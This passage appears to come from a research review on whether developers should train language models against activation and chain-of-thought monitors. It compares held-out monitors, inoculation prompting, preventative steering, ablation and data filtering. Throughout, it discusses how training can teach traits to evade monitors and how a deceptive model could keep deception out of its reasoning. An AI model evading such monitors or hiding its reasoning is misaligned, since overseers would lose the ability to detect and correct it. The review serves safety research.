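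The value of this division depends on whether the two monitors tend to miss the same traits. In the earlier example, 11 of the 100 models are bad after training. If a held-out monitor flags 90% of the bad models and 5% of the good ones, about 1.1 bad and 84.6 good models pass, so 1.3% of the passing models are bad. If the hidden traits are also harder for the held-out monitor to find, and it flags only half of the bad models, then 6.1% of the passing models are bad.

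For a fair comparison, the developer who discards flagged runs should also have both monitors. If the monitors' errors are independent, 0.3% of the models that pass both are bad. The developer discards about 28 models, compared with 14 under the other policy. A held-out monitor therefore makes training against the first one much safer, but it also makes discarding safer.

Goodfire acknowledges that perhaps no two interpretability tools are fully independent. The most successful ones share an assumption about how models represent concepts, so they could all miss a representation that breaks it. The company has more hope for flexible tools, such as language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Researchers could directly measure how much monitors overlap by training a model against one monitor and checking how much worse the others become at detecting the misbehaviour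 that remains.

Some defenders also question how much value keeping monitors out of training preserves. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, agrees that developers probably shouldn't optimise against chains of thought, but warns that this is not a complete solution, because a clever deceptive model could still keep its deception out of them. A held-out monitor also becomes less useful if developers keep adjusting their methods to its results. A commenter on williawa's post credits Herbie Bradley with the suggestion that developers should train on such a monitor once it has little value left as a test.

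But a monitor can be worth keeping out of training even if it is too weak to show that a model is safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thinks the main benefit of leaving chains of thought alone is scientific. Researchers can compare the training environment and the rules given to a model with the reasoning that results. If training shapes the reasoning to look good, researchers can no longer tell which training methods produce good reasoning.

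### Byrnes's exception for a brain-like design

In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Byrnes (2026) accepts the rule for today's language models. He thinks that straightforward training on their internals is almost certainly a very bad idea, unless interpretability becomes thorough enough to detect every problematic thought. He defends research on a different kind of system, modelled on the human brain.

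Byrnes starts from the observation that people feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if they can't see or hear any sign of it. He infers that the brain's innate reward system must respond to particular activity inside a person's learned model of the world. In that sense, the brain already trains on a reading of its own internal activity.

According to Byrnes, this doesn't ruin the reading because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, updating beliefs when predictions turn out wrong and desires in response to reward. A reward based on someone's beliefs therefore changes what they want, without directly changing the beliefs that the reward system reads. A language model has no such division, and reinforcement learning can adjust any of its weights, including those that produce the activations a probe reads.

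Byrnes corrected his argument on 13 February 2026. Suppose the system already has two plans for deceiving people, one that triggers the monitor and one that doesn't. If it uses the plan that escapes the monitor, the reward makes it more likely to use that plan again. The system could also start with a plan that only partly works and improve it in stages. The separation prevents training from directly creating an evasive plan, but not from reinforcing one that already exists. Byrnes still considers the design worth studying, but says it may turn out not to be viable.

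Commenters on his post suggest imitating the separation with gradient routing, a technique that controls which weights a training example can change. Updates based on a monitor would then change only the weights responsible for desires. Nobody knows whether language models have such weights, or whether a developer could create them without making the model less capable. williawa expects this to work better than using a frozen copy of the model, but to be hard to apply to language models.

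### Goodfire's intentional design

Goodfire wants to use interpretability to choose what a model learns from each example, an approach it calls intentional design. Its essay gives the example of texts that work through simple arithmetic in the language of a pirate. Training on many of these texts would teach the model to do arithmetic and also to talk like a pirate, when a developer may want only the arithmetic.

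To see what an example would teach, Goodfire uses features from a sparse autoencoder, as *BLOCK-EM* did. For each feature, it multiplies three things and averages the result over the text:

effect on a feature = average of (strength of the feature × feature direction · gradient)

The result estimates how strongly training on the text would affect that feature. Each feature has a plain-language label, so the developer can see "pirate speech" in the list and decide that the model shouldn't learn it.

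Goodfire warns against simply deleting the pirate direction from the gradient. Training on the text still reinforces pirate talk, so the model finds another way to produce it. The company's principle is that developers shouldn't "fight" gradient descent, and it says other algorithms let them choose what the model learns without creating this conflict. Its stated inspirations include gradient routing and a form of preventative steering, which did well in the OLMo experiment.

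Critics answer that choosing among components works only if the developer knows all of them and interprets each one correctly. Otherwise, training can still teach the trait through the components that nobody has identified. Suppose that 80% of the push towards pirate talk goes through labelled features and 20% through unknown ones. Blocking the labelled features reduces the effect of one update by 80%, but five blocked updates in the same direction have about the same effect as one ordinary update. The model still learns to talk like a pirate, but it learns more slowly and through components that the developer can't monitor.

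This objection is strong against methods that block a change while the loss still rewards it, but weaker against methods that remove the reward. For example, a developer could supply the pirate style during training by adding it to the activations. The model would then gain little by learning the style itself, so training would put little pressure on unknown components to produce it. A developer can test which description fits a given algorithm by training for much longer and checking whether the trait returns in the model's behaviour.

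The two sides disagree less about researching these tools than about using them. Many critics mainly fear that developers of frontier models will adopt the tools before anyone knows how much the tools damage monitoring. Goodfire itself calls all solutions to the loss of an independent test hypothetical, and says they would need extensive testing before use in a frontier training run.

### Training on a monitor only at the end

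Some people would allow training on a monitor under conditions that limit the effects of selection. The developer must do this training last, and must not train the model for new capabilities during or after it. The developer must also run its safety evaluations on the version from before the monitor entered training, and trust the later version no more than the earlier one. A stricter form also requires the developer to make the earlier version as widely available as the later one, so that others can study it.

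In the calculation with 100 faults, one round of removal left about 11. A larger share of them was hidden, but there were far fewer than before, and their number would not rise again without further training. Developers often work in the opposite order, teaching a model to be harmless and then using reinforcement learning to make it more capable. The later stage can reward any faults the earlier one failed to remove.

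The case for training on a monitor at the end conflicts with the case for starting early. williawa and the reply to MacDermott both see advantages in starting while the model is still weak, because its values may be easier to shape and it is less able to evade the test. Training at the end avoids regrowth, but the model is then most capable of evasion. No experiment has compared the two schedules on the same model.

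Evaluating the earlier version also can't reveal problems that the final training causes, such as the long moralising answers in Fel and colleagues' harmfulness runs. The later version therefore needs its own behavioural tests, though a good result on them can't make up for a bad result on the earlier version. This makes the conditional rule most useful for traits that a developer would tolerate in a released model, such as mild sycophancy. If the evaluations find that the earlier version is trying to deceive its developers, the rule doesn't allow them to clear the model for release by training it against the monitor.

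## Using persona monitors without penalising their scores

A developer can use a monitor's score without adding it to the loss. The simplest way is to watch the score during training. They can also stop a run and go back to an earlier checkpoint, choose between finished runs, filter the training data, change the text around each training example, or change the model's activations during training. These options are listed roughly in order of how much they let the monitor shape the finished model, and the monitor's blind spots matter more as that influence grows.

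### Watching a fine-tuning run

Nghiem and colleagues' trait-space monitor uses drift along seven traits to predict how often a checkpoint gives misaligned answers. To calibrate it, they fine-tuned four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four datasets, with three runs for each combination, and had GPT-4o grade answers from 13 checkpoints per run. For each model, they fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the rate of misaligned answers from the seven drifts. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned, and the monitor raised an alarm when it predicted a rate above 6%.

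The researchers tested the monitor on three other datasets and compared it with simpler signals:

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Drift along seven traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Drift along one "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Total distance the activations moved | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The seven-trait monitor's few false alarms all came from runs that later became dangerous. The single "evil" direction flagged most of the dangerous checkpoints, but also a quarter of the safe ones. Fitting it differently cut the false-alarm rate to 8.4% but raised the miss rate to 14.7%. Penalising that one score would probably have hindered a good deal of harmless training.

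The monitor rarely gives advance warning. Of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. Its main benefit is that it is faster than testing written answers. Once calibrated, it needs only the activations from 115 prompts, so the developer can reserve the slower test for checkpoints that trigger an alarm.

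Calibration is also the weak point. When Nghiem and colleagues applied a random forest fitted on the smaller models to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint. Refitting it on that model's own runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4%. Paraphrasing the system prompts that define the traits raised the miss rate on the original models from 1.8% to 8.8% at the same threshold. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and recalibration did not fix this. A developer who trains in several stages therefore can't assume that a monitor from one stage will work in the next.

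### Stopping a run and going back

An alarm gives the developer a reason to pause training, test the model's answers and return to the last checkpoint that behaved well. Little training is lost if checkpoints are frequent enough. In Nghiem and colleagues' LoRA runs, drift built up over about 60 steps, so a checkpoint every 10 steps could track it. When they updated all the weights, drift levelled off within the first 10 steps, so the first checkpoint on that schedule would have come after most of the drift.

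The developer's response to an alarm determines how much pressure the monitor comes under. Suppose the data teaches the trait in every run, and the monitor misses it in 10% of runs. A developer who only restarts with a new random seed after each alarm has a 41% chance of at least one false pass in five attempts (1 − 0.9⁵). Because the developer stops at the first pass, the model they keep has the trait. If the developer instead finds and removes the cause of the alarm, the next run is less likely to have the trait at all.

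### Choosing between finished runs

Choosing the run with the lowest trait score is a form of optimisation, even without gradients. Suppose runs differ in sycophancy with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the monitor's error has the same standard deviation. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the lowest score among 10 runs will be about 2.2 points below average. About 1.1 points of that gap will be a real reduction in sycophancy and the rest will be monitor error, so the score makes the improvement look twice as large as it is.

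Picking the run with the lowest monitor score can do harm if some runs have the trait in a form that scores unusually low. If one run in 100 is like this, a developer who picks the lowest-scoring of five runs gets such a run about 5% of the time. With 100 runs to pick from, the chance rises to 63%. The earlier example of discarding flagged runs used a fixed pass mark, which selects less strongly for low scores than picking the lowest does.

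Even so, the pressure is small compared with that from a penalty. Choosing among 32 runs uses at most five bits of information from the monitor, whereas a penalty uses the monitor at every update. The difference shrinks if a developer automates the search and compares thousands of training settings by the same score.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can also use a monitor to remove examples from a dataset before training on it. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses a system that predicts from a dataset whether fine-tuning on it will misalign a model. The signals behind the prediction also indicate which examples are responsible. A language model given these signals removed problematic examples more accurately than one without them.

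The paper tested this on UltraChat, a set of AI-generated conversations for fine-tuning, and measured misalignment with multiple-choice questions. Across four models, training on data filtered with these signals added the least misalignment, though filtering with an ordinary classifier did as well on one of them. The advantage grew when the researchers made 10% of the data sycophantic. Removing half the data at random did not help. UltraChat already passes OpenAI's fine-tuning filter, so the method found harmful examples that ordinary moderation misses. The multiple-choice results may not carry over to freely written answers.

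Another approach is to estimate what an example does to the model instead of judging how it looks. An influence function estimates how a measured behaviour would change if one training example counted for more. In its simplest form, for a single step of gradient descent, the estimate is

change in misalignment ≈ −step size × (gradient of the example's loss · gradient of the misalignment measure)

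If the two gradients point in opposing directions, the step that fits the example also makes the model more misaligned. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that approximations of this kind can find the examples that increase misalignment and estimate the size of each one's effect.

Neither approach helps much if the trait is spread evenly over the data. If 10,000 examples contribute equally to the trait, removing the 1,000 with the highest scores removes only a tenth of the effect. This may be why filtering did little for OLMo 3. Training data can also pass a safety filter and still teach a model to misbehave, as an Anthropic test showed in October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026).

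### Inoculation prompting

When the developer can't remove the trait from the data, they can instead give the model a different explanation for it. In inoculation prompting, the developer puts an instruction that asks for the trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant," before each training example. The model trains on the examples as usual, and the developer leaves the instruction out after training.

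The instruction works partly by making the bad answers less surprising to the model. Suppose the model gives a malicious word a probability of 0.1 without the instruction and 0.8 with it. Training pushes up the word's logit in proportion to 1 minus its probability, so the instruction reduces the push from 0.9 to 0.2, and the weights change less. Betley and colleagues found something similar. Training on insecure code no longer caused broad misalignment when the user had asked for vulnerabilities.

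*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on strongly "evil" answers. Before training, inoculation prompts lowered the model's average loss per token from 3.70 to 3.36, so it gave each token about 1.4 times the probability on average. After training, a language model rated the trained model's answers for evil from 0 to 100. The average rating was 91.7 with ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6 with an inoculation prompt drawn at random from a set of three.

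A single fixed prompt protected better than a varied set of three. When the training data was sycophantic, the average sycophancy score was 94.1 after ordinary fine-tuning, 41.1 with three prompts and 5.6 with one. But stronger protection also blocked harmless habits. In one test, Grant and colleagues wrote all the evil answers in capital letters. An undefended model then wrote 99.4% of its text in capitals, compared with 54.8% for a model protected by the three prompts. The strongest settings prevented nearly all of the evil behaviour but also blocked most of the capitals.

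Inoculation can also leave a trait that appears only in certain contexts. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* (2026) lists inoculation among the methods that suppress emergent misalignment on the standard tests, but these tests normally leave out the training prompt. In *Preventative steering has advantages over inoculation*, Samyani restored the prompt during testing. In a mathematics task where users proposed wrong answers, models trained with inoculation became more sycophantic under the restored prompt than models trained with preventative steering.

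Samyani's results on emergent misalignment are weaker. They rest on eight questions, and undefended models gave misaligned answers only 1.4% and 2.6% of the time in the two settings tested. A commenter on the post doubts that such small differences are statistically meaningful.

### Preventative steering

Preventative steering supplies the trait through the activations instead of the prompt. The developer first computes a trait direction as a difference of means. During fine-tuning on the usual loss, the developer adds a multiple of this direction to every token's activations at a chosen layer, then stops adding it once training ends.

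As a simplified example, suppose the training answers correspond to a trait score of 3, the model starts at 0, and the loss is the squared difference between the total score and 3. Ordinary training raises the model's own score to 3. If the developer adds 2 during training, the model's own score rises only to 1, where it remains after the developer stops adding 2. If the developer adds 3, the total is already 3, so the model's own score stays at 0. If the developer adds 5, the total starts too high, so training lowers the model's own score to −2.

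Grant and colleagues found that useful steering usually overshoots. Steering at a strength of 0.75, where the loss was lowest, or slightly above it gave only limited protection. At their standard strength of 2, steering raised the loss from 3.70 to 3.97 and reversed the training signal along the "evil" direction, so gradient descent pushed activations away from the trait. The evil score after training was 33.3. A random vector of the same length gave almost no protection.

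The reversal explains only part of the effect. In shorter runs, Grant and colleagues kept the steering but deleted the part of the gradient that lies along the "evil" direction. The evil score rose from 23.6 to 43.2, still far below the 90.0 of an undefended model. Steering must therefore also change what the model learns in other directions.

Steering can also remove much of a trait the model already has, while inoculation removes far less. Grant and colleagues took a model already trained on the strongly evil answers and trained it on them again. Compared with undefended training, steering lowered the evil score by 61.0 points, while inoculation with the three-prompt set lowered it by 0.7. In a model with a milder form of the trait, steering lowered the score by 28.2 points, and single fixed inoculation prompts lowered it by 4.8 on average.

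In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) found that a model trained with the method can still learn much of what the data is supposed to teach. They taught a model 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, which also made it hallucinate more. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%. With enough preventative steering to bring hallucination back to its original level, accuracy was 79%. When they instead subtracted the hallucination direction after training, while the model answered, accuracy was 37%.

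Other tests were less favourable. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers and tried a range of steering strengths. Sycophancy scores started between 89% and 100%. At the highest strength, they fell to 28% in Llama 3.1 8B but only to 60% and 76% in the two Qwen models. Hallucination stayed at 70% or more in all three.

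Steering also changed behaviour that nobody had targeted. In the hallucination runs on Llama, the share of harmful requests that succeeded on the HarmBench test fell from 61% to 22%, although the model still hallucinated almost as much. The fine-tuning data had weakened refusals, so much of this drop may only have reversed that damage. In the sycophancy runs on the same model, the share rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Scores on MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark, barely moved, so they did not reveal either change. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once.

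### Concept ablation

Concept ablation removes the trait direction during training instead of adding it. At a chosen layer, the training code subtracts the part of each activation that lies along the direction:

new activation = activation − (projection × trait direction)

For the activation (2, 1) and the trait direction (0.6, 0.8), the projection is 2.0. Subtracting 2.0 times the trait direction leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a trait score of zero. Later layers can't use the blocked direction to fit the training answers, and no gradient reaches earlier layers along it. The developer switches the subtraction off after training. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* describes earlier work in which models trained this way learned a narrow task with less misaligned behaviour.

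Steering supplies the trait that would help fit the data, so learning it would do little to reduce the loss. Ablation removes the trait, so if the trait would help fit the data, training can rebuild it along other directions, as in the linear analysis by Fel and colleagues. We therefore expect ablation to lose its effect sooner than steering in long runs, but this prediction comes from a simple model.

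Blocking the gradient alone may achieve very little. When Grant and colleagues deleted the gradient's component along the "evil" direction and left the activations unchanged, the evil score after one pass through the data was 89.6, compared with 90.0 for ordinary training. This result covers one trait and one direction, and blocking several directions at once could work better.

### Whether the monitor still works afterwards

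Filtering, inoculation, steering and ablation leave the monitor's score out of the loss, so unlike a penalty, they don't directly reward the model for shifting a trait to where the monitor can't detect it. They can still change the monitor's readings. Steering does so most clearly, because it acts along the direction the monitor measures.

Grant and colleagues measured how far each trained model's activations had moved along the "evil" direction, with no prompt or steering present:

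| Training | Evil score of answers | Change in reading from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.7 | +5.7 |
| Inoculation prompting | 31.6 | +2.2 |
| Preventative steering | 33.3 | −7.0 |

The inoculated and steered models behaved about equally badly, but their readings moved opposite ways. A drift metric on the evil direction would have rated the steered model less evil than the original, even though the steered model gave many more evil answers than we would expect from the original. In a separate one-pass experiment, a model trained on normal answers had an evil score of 0.0. Grant and colleagues report the scores and readings separately and don't compare them, so this comparison is suggestive at most.

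The monitor may only need a new threshold, and testing it on labelled examples would show whether that is enough. But a developer who has steered the model with a direction shouldn't treat a low reading along that direction as evidence that the trait is absent.

Filtering and inoculation need the same test, because Wehner and Fritz's toxicity experiments suggest that training can make a trait harder for a monitor to detect even when it doesn't use an activation score.

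### A workable division of monitors

These results suggest giving each monitor a separate job and deciding on the jobs before training starts.

| Check | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Working monitor | Drift along several traits at every checkpoint | Deciding when to pause, go back or inspect the data |
| Held-out monitor | Nonlinear probes at other layers, fitted on examples from another source | Judging the finished model |
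| Refitted probes | New linear and nonlinear probes on the final model | Finding out whether the working monitor still reads the trait |
| Behavioural tests | Prompts to which the trait and the intended behaviour give different answers | Finding out whether the model shows the trait |

The developer can use the working monitor's scores to make decisions but keeps them out of the loss and the reward. The monitor should track several traits, since a single direction gave many false alarms. Before training, the developer runs it on a few harmless fine-tuning runs to learn how much the scores change when nothing is wrong. If the monitor later raises an alarm, the developer tests the model's answers. If the test confirms a problem, the developer finds the cause in the data or the training tasks, fixes it and resumes from an earlier checkpoint. Counting restarts and rejected runs shows how much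 the developer has used the monitor to select models.

The held-out monitor should differ from the working one in more than its training examples, because two projections at the same layer can both fail if the trait's direction changes there. If the held-out monitor detects a problem, the developer can fix the cause. But repeated adjustments based on its results would turn it into another working monitor, and the next model would then need a new held-out monitor.

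Refitted probes help developers interpret the training records. If the working monitor fails on labelled examples from the final model but a new probe succeeds, the monitor's low readings late in training are no longer evidence of good behaviour. The developer can run the same labelled examples through saved checkpoints to find out when the monitor stopped working and which earlier readings are still reliable.

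Behavioural tests need to cover the contexts that training used. After inoculation, this means testing with and without the inoculation prompt. When Grant and colleagues tested defended models with a system prompt different from the one in training, most of the remaining evil behaviour disappeared. Testing only with the new prompt would have made the models look better than they were. Tang and colleagues' results are a reason to add several tests of refusal, because in every model they studied, at least two safety benchmarks gave conflicting results on the effect of steering against sycophancy.

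The parts of the design have some experimental support, but the design as a whole is untested. Nghiem and colleagues never used their monitor's alarms to change a run, so its low error rates may not hold after repeated restarts. It is also unknown how often two kinds of monitor miss the same trait. The biggest gap concerns reinforcement learning. Nghiem and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, where the training answers are fixed, and leave open whether the same seven drifts would reveal a model that is learning to exploit its reward.
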